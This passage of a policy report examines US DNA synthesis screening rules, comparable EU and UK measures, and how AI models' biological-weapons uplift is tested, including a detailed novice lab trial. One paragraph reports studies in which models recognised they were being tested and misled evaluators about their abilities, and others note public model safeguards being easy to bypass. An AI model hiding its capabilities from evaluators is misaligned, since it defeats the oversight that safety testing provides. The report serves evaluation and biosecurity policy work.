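Under the policy, anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding, directly or through another institution, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must use NIST-verified software to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of a sequence). It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

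The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a report in *Science*. On that schedule, the policy takes full effect in October 2027, the month NTI also gives. Most of the policy is not yet in force, and laboratories are preparing for it.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Compliance also affects payments under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, so a university that claimed grant money while ignoring the policy could face legal action.

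These penalties are heavy compared with those in other texts in this area. A large research university may depend on hundreds of federal grants, and a professor who bought from an unapproved supplier to save a little money could put all of them at risk. Universities will probably respond by taking purchasing decisions away from individual laboratories. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom 王 quotes, expects a lot of extra work for biosafety officers.

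#### Who does the checking

Under the 2024 framework, the government relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. NIST is now to set the standards and verify the screening software, while the health and agriculture departments keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from the research training provider CITI Program. NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and test suppliers by trying to get orders past their screening.

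This arrangement settles several questions that the AI standards leave open. A DNA supplier will not choose its own list of dangerous sequences, and someone else will test whether it catches them, whereas a company that follows NIST's Generative AI Profile chooses its own threshold for biological risk. Part of the reason is that it's easier to check whether software flags a known sequence than to measure how much a chatbot helps a beginner.

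NIST may struggle to do all this in time. Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that the agency has a lot to finish in a short period and that its funding is uncertain. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". If the money doesn't arrive, the deadlines for grantees could pass before suppliers have much verified software to use.

The rules for benchtop synthesisers are also stricter. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. Under the new policy, a machine must not run any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This applies only to new machines, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back.

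#### The people it leaves out

The policy applies to private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals only if they take federal money. The non-state actors who worried the Seoul ministers are unlikely to receive any. The policy binds university scientists, but it protects against people it doesn't cover only to the extent that it changes how suppliers treat all customers.

A supplier that has bought verified software for its university customers may well find it simpler to use it to screen every order. Esvelt hopes this will happen and thinks it would make synthetic DNA harder for skilled people acting alone to get. He also criticised the 50-nucleotide minimum, which he thinks still leaves a gap.

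NTI is less confident about suppliers that have no federally funded customers. These suppliers have little reason to pay for screening and a strong incentive to compete on price with firms that do. Before the new policy, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) observed that some American suppliers, and many abroad, skipped screening to save money, putting those that screened at a disadvantage. The new policy "encourages" its application to all orders, but there is no mechanism to ensure this.

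An executive policy is also easier to change than a law. The White House must review this one at least every four years, and a new president could withdraw it sooner. The 2024 framework had been in full operation for nine days when an order was issued to replace it.

Congress could solve both problems. A Senate bill that Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders, whoever the customer is, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has its own bill. Major American suppliers support legislation that covers the whole market, presumably because it would stop rivals from undercutting them.

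NTI wants sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. A California bill, AB 1864, proposed similar requirements for that state. Gammack welcomed the effort but would prefer a national law, because suppliers would find differing state rules hard to administer and customers could order from another state.

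### The EU and the UK

The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in December 2025. Most of the proposal aims to help European biotechnology companies, but it would also require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and the customers who place them. Like the AI Act, it would apply to companies directly. It would apply regardless of who funds the customer's research, which would avoid the largest gap in the American policy. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a final text, and they could weaken or delay the screening duties.

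In October 2024, the British government published voluntary screening guidance, which asks suppliers to check sequences and customers and includes advice for DNA buyers. In the May 2026 press release, the Australian campaigners listed the UK, the EU, New Zealand and the United States among the places moving towards requirements.

| Text | Who is supposed to screen | What makes them do it | Stage |
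|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 20688-2 | Companies that adopt it | Their own choice, a contract or a law | Published in 2024 |
| US national policy | Suppliers with federally funded life-sciences customers | The customers could lose their funding | Issued in November 2026, full force in October 2027 |
| EU Biotech Act | Suppliers to the EU market | EU law, if it passes | Proposed in December 2025 |
| UK guidance | Suppliers and equipment makers | Nothing legally | Published in October 2024 |

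The US policy is the strictest of the four in practice, although the EU proposal would reach more customers. The US policy could also influence suppliers abroad. Hopkins argues that conditions on access to the American market may spread screening around the world through economic incentives, without a treaty. A foreign supplier that wants to sell to American universities will have to get onto the approved list, but the policy won't affect suppliers that sell only at home or only to private customers.

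### Orders that nobody screens

A person who wants to avoid screening needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

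If 80 of 100 suppliers screened orders and 72 of those caught a particular dangerous order, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would be caught 72% of the time, but one who knew which 20 didn't screen could order from them and never be caught. This is why another of the Sentinel Bio goals is for policies and public disclosures to leave a would-be attacker unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

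The American list of approved suppliers partly works against that goal. Buyers need a public list to know which suppliers they may use, but it also reveals which companies have not qualified. Some of those companies will screen anyway, so the list doesn't show which ones don't. The only complete solution is to require every supplier to screen, because there would then be no unscreened suppliers to conceal.

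No single country can require screening across the whole market. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk, though those providers' share of orders could be quite different. If only the United States required screening, some customers could order from a country that didn't.

In May 2026, more than 120 experts, parliamentarians and members of the public asked Australia's agriculture minister to block imports of synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that don't screen orders. Import permits did not require screening, but the signatories argued that existing law already let the government add that condition. Border rules are attractive for a country with a small synthesis industry because they reach foreign suppliers without negotiations with foreign governments. However, enforcement depends on customs officers knowing what is in very small parcels.

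Screening also can't stop an attacker who doesn't need to order DNA. Gronvall told *Science* that there are many ways to modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch. A government with a secret weapons programme could make its own, or order through a reputable laboratory. And a supplier sees only a sequence and a customer, so it can't tell whether a chatbot has been helping someone with the laboratory work for months. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only "one of many" tools, and wants more money for vaccines and hospitals' emergency preparations, which would help in any epidemic.

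ChinaTalk proposes putting synthesis screening on the agenda of the US–China talks on AI. DNA suppliers would bear most of the burden, so neither government would have to slow down its AI companies. The proposal is also narrow enough to discuss without settling what counts as a dangerous model. Compliance would be easier to check than it is for most promises about AI, because inspectors could place test orders and see which ones arrived. Both governments would have to agree on who places those orders.

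## How biological risk from AI models is tested

Researchers test parts of the biological risk from an AI model, such as whether it can answer hard questions about viruses or whether it helps a beginner with harmless laboratory work. They can't test the whole risk directly, because that would mean asking volunteers to build a biological weapon. Inspectors can test a DNA supplier more directly, by placing an order and seeing whether it arrives.

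The results so far are hard to reconcile. Models outscore specialists on some written tests, but in the only large laboratory trial, beginners with AI completed the main tasks about as often as beginners without it. That trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of 2026 models.

### Question sets

The quickest method is an exam. Researchers write difficult questions, collect answers from a model and from human specialists, and compare the scores. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists answering within their own areas got 22.1%. In a post for METR (2026), a researcher who helped run the laboratory trial says that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on such questions.

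These scores are impressive, but the leading model got more than half of the questions wrong. A beginner might spend a week acting on a wrong answer that a specialist could have noticed and ignored.

Exams used to be most useful for ruling danger out. If a model did worse than specialists on every set of questions, its developer could reasonably argue that it wouldn't replace a specialist. Models now beat specialists on most of these sets, according to METR, so developers can no longer use exam scores to make that argument. The exams also can't show that a model is dangerous, because nobody has to carry out the answers.

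Scores can also be misleading in other ways. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model may have seen the questions during training. It also cites research in which rewording reasoning problems cut models' scores by as much as 65%. Most exams are only in English, so their scores are weak evidence of what a model can do in other languages.

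Written laboratory plans are also difficult to mark. A computer can mark multiple-choice answers, but a written plan needs an expert, who is slow and expensive, or a second AI model. At RAND, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested an AI model as a grader in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* and concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study. One problem was writing a marking scheme that accounted for the order of the steps, which is important because the right steps in the wrong order can ruin an experiment.

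### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming for biological risk, people acting as attackers usually write a plan, with or without help from an AI model, and specialists judge whether it could work.

Early exercises found little uplift. In a RAND exercise that Chan and colleagues describe, judges' viability ratings showed no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a language model. OpenAI ran a similar evaluation of GPT-4 with 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students. The model raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither increase was statistically significant.

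RAND's participants used public models, which sometimes refused to help, while OpenAI gave its participants a research version with fewer restrictions. The RAND exercise therefore partly measured how well the safeguards worked, and its result is weaker evidence of what the same models could do without them.

Both exercises are also old by the standards of AI. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, PhD-level biologists who used the model earned 64% of the available marks, while those with only the internet earned 37%, a statistically significant difference. The judges still did not consider the best plans fully viable.

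The Anthropic result is more worrying than the earlier ones, partly because the people who benefited were already experts. But the exercise covers only written plans and leaves out the months of practical work that would follow. The judges can't safely try a plan out, so they may approve one that would fail or reject one that a determined group could fix.

### Testing the safeguards

Testers can also send a model harmful requests and count how many it refuses. This doesn't measure ability, because a model that refuses every dangerous request may still know a great deal about pathogens, and a weaker model may answer every request without providing anything useful.

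In Zhang and colleagues' study of beginners, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models despite their safeguards. It is hard to know how alarming this is, because companies deliberately let models provide a lot of dual-use information. Still, the result suggests that the safeguards on public models would not have stopped most beginners from getting help with the study's tasks.

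A model can refuse every request in a test and still answer some harmful requests in use. A model that answers 1% of harmful requests has about a 5% chance of refusing every request in a 300-request test (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). If it received 10,000 harmful requests a year, it would answer about 100. This calculation assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, but an attacker who gets a refusal can keep trying.

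Testers need a second set of questions, from ordinary biologists, because a model that refused to discuss viruses would do very well on the first set but be useless to a vaccine laboratory. METR argues in a post that developers should build and release their filters before a trial shows an urgent need for them, partly because customers' complaints help them reduce wrongful refusals.

### Agent tasks

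An AI agent carries out the work itself, so testers can check what it produces as well as the advice it gives. Chan and colleagues describe ABC-Bench, a set of tasks that includes designing DNA fragments and programming laboratory equipment. Every agent tested did better than the median human expert. In three laboratory checks, a liquid-handling robot followed instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high and assembled DNA with the expected sequences.

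This is stronger evidence than an exam score because it produced something physical, but it doesn't show that an agent could run a project from beginning to end. The tasks were fairly short and had clear definitions of success, and people had to provide the robot and the materials.

An agent's ability also depends on the software around the model. *BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026) tested a biomedical model alone and an agent built on that model with the same biology and chemistry questions. The model got 74.6% right and the agent 78.5%.

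The agent's answers differed from the model's more than the small increase in the total suggests. Out of every 1,000 questions, the model alone got 254 wrong, and the agent answered nearly half of those correctly. This added roughly 120 correct answers, but the total rose by only 39, so the agent must have got about 80 questions wrong that the model had got right. A developer that looked only at the totals could miss new abilities on particular topics.

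Provatas and colleagues found that two scientific AI agents engaged with the kinds of worrying requests that standalone chatbots mostly refused. A company's tests of its own chatbot may therefore reveal little about a product that another firm builds with the same model.

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND studied agents that operate specialised biological software and concluded that the agents' design abilities warrant targeted testing. The experts in INHR's US–China dialogue had similarly recommended that governments test combinations of models and tools.

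### Beginners at a computer

Controlled trials measure uplift most directly, because they compare people who have an AI model with similar people who don't. The easiest trials to run use tasks that participants can finish at a computer.

Zhang and colleagues gave beginners eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the most demanding. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), though that ratio doesn't show how often either group was right. On three of the four sets with expert scores, beginners with AI did better than experts who had only the internet.

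The models working alone often did better than the beginners using them. Some participants must have ignored good answers, made them worse or failed to ask for them. Uplift could therefore increase as people learn to use the models better, even if the models don't improve.

### The laboratory trial

None of these methods tests whether a person can make an experiment work. The fullest evidence on that comes from a trial that Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the complete results.

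The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and paid them by the hour. After giving them four hours of training in how to use AI, the researchers randomly assigned 77 to a group with AI and the internet and 76 to a group with the internet alone. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters that normally catch dangerous requests switched off.

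Five tasks together imitated the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

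The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

#### What the result rules out

So few people succeeded that one more finishing in either group would have noticeably changed the difference between the groups. The range of plausible effects therefore matters more than the difference itself. Hong and colleagues used a method designed for small counts.

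It starts with a 95% interval for each group. A result of 4 out of 77 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.0% to 12.6%, and 5 out of 76 with a rate from 2.8% to 14.5%. The observed difference is −1.4 percentage points. To find the limits for the difference, the method combines the distances from each group's result to the ends of its interval:

- Lower limit: −1.4 − √(3.2² + 7.9²) = −9.9 points
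- Upper limit: −1.4 + √(7.4² + 3.8²) = 6.9 points

In the first line, 3.2 is the distance from the AI group's 5.2% down to 2.0%, and 7.9 is the distance from the internet group's 6.6% up to 14.5%. The second line uses the distances in the other directions.

The interval includes zero, so AI may have made no difference. The trial also doesn't rule out that AI made people considerably less likely to finish, or that it increased their success rate by 6.9 percentage points, which would roughly double a rate of 6.6% to 13.5%.

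The interval does rule out a very large effect. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, a difference of 21.6 points. Biologists and experienced forecasters expected 12% and 27%, a difference of 15 points. Both differences are well outside the interval.

The tasks were much harder than expected, so the trial had little power to detect a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues estimate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

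When very few people succeed at a task, a capability threshold set in percentage points may miss a change that one set as a ratio would catch. Northlake, the invented company in the section on Europe, set its threshold at an increase of 10 percentage points, and the models in this trial would be below it. If the threshold were a doubling of the success rate, the same data would be inconclusive.

#### The individual tasks

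More people completed individual tasks than the whole sequence, so these results are somewhat more informative. The table gives the AI group's success rate minus the internet group's, in percentage points.

| Task | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 4.2 | −8.6 to 16.9 |
| Growing cells | 13.6 | −1.8 to 28.1 |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 | −14.9 to 9.2 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 6.3 | −5.2 to 17.8 |
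| Measuring RNA | 3.8 | −5.6 to 13.4 |
| All three core tasks | −1.4 | −9.9 to 6.9 |

Every interval includes zero, though the one for growing cells barely does. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. This is probably the best evidence of real uplift in the trial, but Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, which makes it more likely that one result would look significant by chance.

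The researchers later combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which used the results for each task to inform the estimates for the others and accounted for differences in participants' skill. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated success rate with AI was 1.42 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%.

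If 20% of people could do a task with the internet alone, a ratio of 1.42 would mean that about 28% could do it with AI. The ends of the interval would mean about 15% and 52%. The combined analysis therefore leans towards a modest benefit, but it is also consistent with no benefit or a more than twofold increase. It is weaker evidence than the planned comparison because the researchers designed it after they had seen how few people finished.

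People with AI generally got further even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last step of assembling DNA.

### Why exam scores didn't carry over

This is less help than might be expected from a model that outscores virologists, partly because experts write the exam questions, using the correct terms and including the relevant details. A beginner whose cells are dying has to notice the problem, describe it without knowing which details matter, and then decide whether to believe the answer.

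Laboratory work consists of many steps, and an exam usually tests them one at a time. Someone with a 90% chance of getting each step right has about a 35% chance of completing a ten-step procedure. Raising the chance for each step to 95% raises the overall chance to about 60%. A model that made only some of the steps easier would have less effect, because people could still fail at the others.

Beginners needed some visual help. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, although a photograph might have shown what was wrong. But using AI more does not seem to have helped, since heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

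Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while those in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

#### Bad advice

The AI group may have been right to lose confidence, because the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for the DNA task. The group requested its first materials sooner than the internet group but was no quicker to request the correct ones.

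Rodriguez and colleagues, as described earlier, found the same problem in the transcripts and better advice from newer models.

The results for growing cells also suggest that manual skill was less of an obstacle than many people assumed. Biologists usually learn this work from a colleague, because it requires careful handling and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet 55.3% of the people who had only the internet managed it. Assembling DNA, which depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials, was much harder for both groups. Both results fit Jia and colleagues' warning against relying on inexperience as a defence.

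#### Too easy or too hard?

The trial differed from a real attempt in ways that could make its results too high or too low. A real beginner would have a harder time in some respects, because the trial's participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain restricted materials or avoid attention. Participants also worked on simplified tasks and never had to combine them into one project.

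On the other hand, participants worked alone for at most four hours a day, could not study at home and stopped after eight weeks. A motivated group could share the work, take longer and use software that someone else had built to make the models more useful. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

### Trials since 2025

Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended, when companies were selling better models. METR's post describes this delay as a basic problem because a company often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

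The post proposes running a trial about every six months and using exams to test models in between. That would work reasonably well for a model on a company's own servers, because the company could strengthen the safeguards if a later trial found a problem. It would not work for a model that people had already downloaded.

Finding people to run the trial seems to have been a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Setting up the trial took a team of four more than a year, though a second trial should be quicker.

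Two trials a year at the same price would cost $3.8 million, which the large AI companies could easily split. But there is still no public laboratory result for 2026 models, so anyone estimating how much current models help beginners with lab work has to extrapolate from results for older models.

The gap is even larger for experts. Studies such as Anthropic's test experts' plans, but no published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists in the laboratory. Such a trial would be difficult, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new. It may also be more important, since experts need less help to become dangerous. Chan and colleagues recommend that evaluators report uplift separately for each kind of user and measure planning, physical work and recovery from mistakes separately.

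Even if a trial had a clear result, estimating the risk of an outbreak from it would take judgement. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, they would associate that with a doubling of the chance of an outbreak caused by people. They evidently thought that other obstacles would still stop most attempts. After they saw the results of the completed trial and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together, so the trial was useful even without a clear answer.

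### How researchers assess biological design tools

Biological design tools mainly help people who already know what they want to design, so a trial with beginners would be a poor test of them. Researchers use several other methods.

One method is to review what each tool can do and who can get it. Of the 57 tools examined closely in the survey of 1,107 mentioned earlier, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Chan and colleagues note that the survey found no correlation between how useful a tool could be for misuse and how easy it was to obtain. Developers therefore did not seem to be restricting the riskier tools more than the others. This kind of review can identify tools that need closer testing, but it relies largely on what developers have published about them.

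Another method is to make something harmless that a tool has designed and see whether it physically works, which an exam can't show. Researchers used the genome models Evo and Evo 2 to design viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 were viable. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo designed proteins that attached to their targets 3 to 300 times as strongly as proteins from earlier methods.

The relevance of AI-designed viruses to weapons is less certain. Designing a virus that infects bacteria doesn't show that a model can design one that infects people, which is far more complex. According to Chan and colleagues, the sequences that Evo 2 generates still lack some features of natural genomes. Another group found that the working viruses it designed closely resembled known ones. Testing a dangerous design directly would settle the question, but it could also produce a dangerous virus.

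Researchers also test whether a developer's precautions last, as in the retraining of Evo 2 described earlier. That team retrained the model on data from 110 viruses that infect humans, which restored its ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. A test of the original model would not have revealed this, so developers who publish a tool need to assess what it could do after others modify it.

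### What governments test

Government institutes can do some tests that outside researchers can't. Companies may give them early access to a model, and officials with security clearances can use weapons information that is too dangerous to publish. As a result, the public sees few details of these tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute has developed long-form tasks, in which a model writes out a whole scientific procedure instead of choosing an answer. In December 2025 the institute reported that models had overtaken PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. It also found that models with tools such as internet search could do more of the design work that precedes an experiment. Hong and colleagues count the institute's hands-on laboratory work among earlier studies that were small, short or both, so the institute's strongest results seem to concern advice and planning.

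In late 2024 the UK and US AI Safety Institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in several areas, including biology.

The wider international network of institutes has also run joint tests. Its published exercises in 2024 and 2025 covered topics such as performance in different languages, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity, and none focused on biological weapons. That may be because a good biology test includes questions about what makes a pathogen dangerous, which a government might not want to send to every member. The institutes could still agree on less sensitive matters, such as how to recruit beginners or how much time to give them, which would make their separate results easier to compare.

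Some models behave differently during a test, a newer problem that secrecy can't solve. Bengio and colleagues describe a few studies in which models recognized that they were being tested and gave answers that misled the evaluators about their abilities. The evidence comes mainly from artificial settings, and it is unclear how often this happens in practice. If it happened in a biological test, the score would understate the model's abilities, and the model could pass as safe.

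The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that general-purpose models can provide detailed information relevant to biological weapons, including expert-level laboratory instructions. It also finds that judging how much the need for materials and equipment limits people's ability to make these weapons is still difficult.

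## Reasons for and against naming biological risk

Governments have to decide what to put in an agreement while tests of AI models leave the size of the biological risk uncertain. The case for naming biological weapons is good, partly because naming them has few drawbacks. Most of the serious objections are to setting a threshold for how much help from AI is too much, or to placing a binding duty on companies and researchers.

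### Three choices that people confuse

Drafters can name a hazard, set a threshold and make a duty binding in any combination. The Seoul ministers named biological weapons but set no threshold and made no binding commitments. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act binds companies without mentioning biology. Anthropic's policy names biological weapons and describes thresholds, but Anthropic can rewrite it. California's SB 53 is a binding law that names biological weapons and lets each company choose its own thresholds.

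Confusing these choices makes agreements look stronger than they are, as in the headline about "red lines" after the Seoul summit. It can also make a modest proposal look threatening, because a government that dislikes regulation may resist a sentence about biology even when it would impose no rules.

### The case for naming it

If an agreement only requires developers to look for "serious risk", they can decide what that means. If it names biological weapons, they at least know what to test for. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory assessed whether GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks, such as keeping cells alive. The researchers could choose those tasks because they knew which hazard they were studying. INHR, which runs the US–China expert dialogue described earlier,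 recommends that governments first develop tests for biological capabilities that could cause global harm, because identifying every kind of risk is too difficult.

The strongest objection to naming biological risk is that a name doesn't produce a good test. "Biological weapon" covers everything from a lone beginner with a chatbot to a government with its own laboratories, and a test designed for one may be useless for assessing the other. But that is a reason to describe the hazard in more detail, and "serious risk" covers a far wider range of cases.

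Another argument for naming biological risk is that states have already taken the hardest step, which was to renounce biological weapons. INHR wants governments to reaffirm that norm and build on it. Countries that disagree about free speech or surveillance can still agree that nobody should use AI to make a biological weapon. That agreement supports naming the hazard but doesn't help anyone set a threshold.

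Outbreaks also cross borders, so a country could regulate its own AI companies perfectly and still suffer from one that began elsewhere. The 1918 influenza infected about a third of the world's population and killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people in under two years, Steph Guerra writes in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026).

The argument that biological risk crosses borders is weaker for weapons that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. INHR limits its recommendations to harms with a global impact, which fits the argument about borders but leaves out an attack that kills thousands of people in one city.

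### RAND's nine safeguards

RAND's strategy of August 2026 provides the most detailed case for cooperation. Guerra and her colleagues considered events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19 and examined where along the path to an attack somebody could intervene. They recommend nine safeguards, which RAND groups as follows:

- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. They include safeguards for open-source models and managed access to sensitive systems.
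- One expands the screening of customers and products for materials that could go into a weapon.
- Two detect misuse, through real-time monitoring of how people use AI models and through sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.
- Three deter attackers through early warning, rapid response to outbreaks, and attribution, which means working out who was responsible.

The safeguards overlap because Guerra assumes that somebody will find a way around each of them. She told RAND that safeguards on AI models wouldn't be enough to slow down state programmes, but that deterrence might work.

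RAND also found that several of the nine lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Safeguards on open models are one example. Guerra's team tested several models that anyone can download and found their abilities comparable to those of the leading models. Removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. By contrast, a country that develops vaccines faster protects its own people whatever other countries do.

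Shared warnings also depend on cooperation. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, separate companies may each see ambiguous signs that form a worrying pattern only when someone combines them.

Suppose one person among a million customers is planning an attack. An AI company, a DNA supplier and an equipment seller each have a warning sign that appears for half of attackers and 1% of innocent customers. Any one sign would flag about 10,000 innocent people, so the chance that a flagged person is the attacker would be about 1 in 20,000. If the signs are independent, only about one innocent person would show all three, and the chance would rise to about 1 in 9. Real signs would work less well, because a legitimate virologist might easily show all three. None of the companies could check for all three signs alone, and they may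 be in different countries.

But cooperation among a few governments may not be enough. Yang (2026) argues in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that most AI risk is unlike nuclear weapons, which belong to a handful of states and stay in known places. Merely mentioning biology in a declaration also wouldn't make any of RAND's safeguards work better. RAND's finding therefore mainly supports common duties and shared systems, although governments would have to name the hazard to decide which warnings to share.

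### Is the evidence good enough?

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) argued that the available science didn't support popular concerns about AI and biology. It reviewed four exercises in which people used language models to plan attacks. One suggested a clear danger, but the researchers had not compared the models with internet search. Two others, the early RAND and OpenAI exercises described in the previous section, found no clear uplift. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without enough detail for outsiders to assess it.

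Peppin and colleagues also doubted that biological design tools posed an immediate danger, partly because the training data are expensive to generate and often proprietary. But they called dismissing the risk altogether "irresponsible", and despite their doubts, two of them were involved in the EU code of practice, which names biological risk.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), from a committee that advised the US government, reached a similar view of design tools. It found that the tools could design toxins, though the harm would probably stay local. They could model only some of the features that make a pathogen more dangerous, and none could design an entirely new virus. The committee knew of no dataset that could train a tool to design one, and it considered physical production a major obstacle.

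Some of this is now out of date. Researchers have since used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria, though these closely resembled known ones. In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering argues that AI still can't invent a virus from scratch. The evidence on language models has also grown stronger, at least for written plans, but the main laboratory trial was inconclusive. By July 2026, the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* said the models could give "meaningful technical guidance" throughout the process of engineering a pathogen.

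Guerra told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that AI hadn't yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. She argues for acting now because some safeguards will take years to build.

The National Academies committee suggested preparing with an "if-then" strategy. If researchers collect a certain kind of data, officials start watching for the ability that data might make possible. If a model gains that ability, officials assess the risk and consider safeguards. Governments can use this strategy without agreeing that AI is dangerous today, but they do have to agree on what would change their minds.

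#### How many people would want to?

Steph Batalis of Georgetown University makes a different sceptical argument in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. She notes that having the skills to carry out a biological attack doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use them. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, but biological attacks are extremely rare.

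This is reassuring about trained biologists, but less so about everyone else. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a biological attack if able to. Among 250,000 trained biologists, the expected number of attackers would be 0.25. If AI gave the same ability to 100 million people, it would be 100. The example exaggerates what AI can do, because most of those people would still have no laboratory or materials. But it shows that past attacks are a poor guide to future risk if the number of capable people changes a lot.

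Recent evidence about intent is ambiguous. According to War on the Rocks, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people hid their location while seeking Claude's help to make a pathogen or toxin more potent. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes what appears to be the same disclosure and adds that the users were working scientists. Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm.

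### Models or materials?

Whatever a model tells someone, they still need materials to make a weapon. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the main defence against AI-related biological risk is the ability to stop outbreaks of known viruses, since actors still depend on the biology supply chain. The US government has also addressed materials, by attaching conditions to federal life-sciences funding. According to the Congressional Research Service, November's DNA screening policy places responsibility on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of AI models or biological design tools.

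Controlling materials may well be the better first step, because inspectors can check it more easily. But the National Academies committee warned that existing design tools could produce toxins that get past DNA screening. That risk is one reason for the eight of RAND's nine safeguards that don't directly control materials.

This objection is about who should have a duty to act. An agreement could name biological weapons as an AI risk and still require DNA suppliers, rather than AI companies, to address it. INHR recommends duties for both.

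### Medicine and poorer countries

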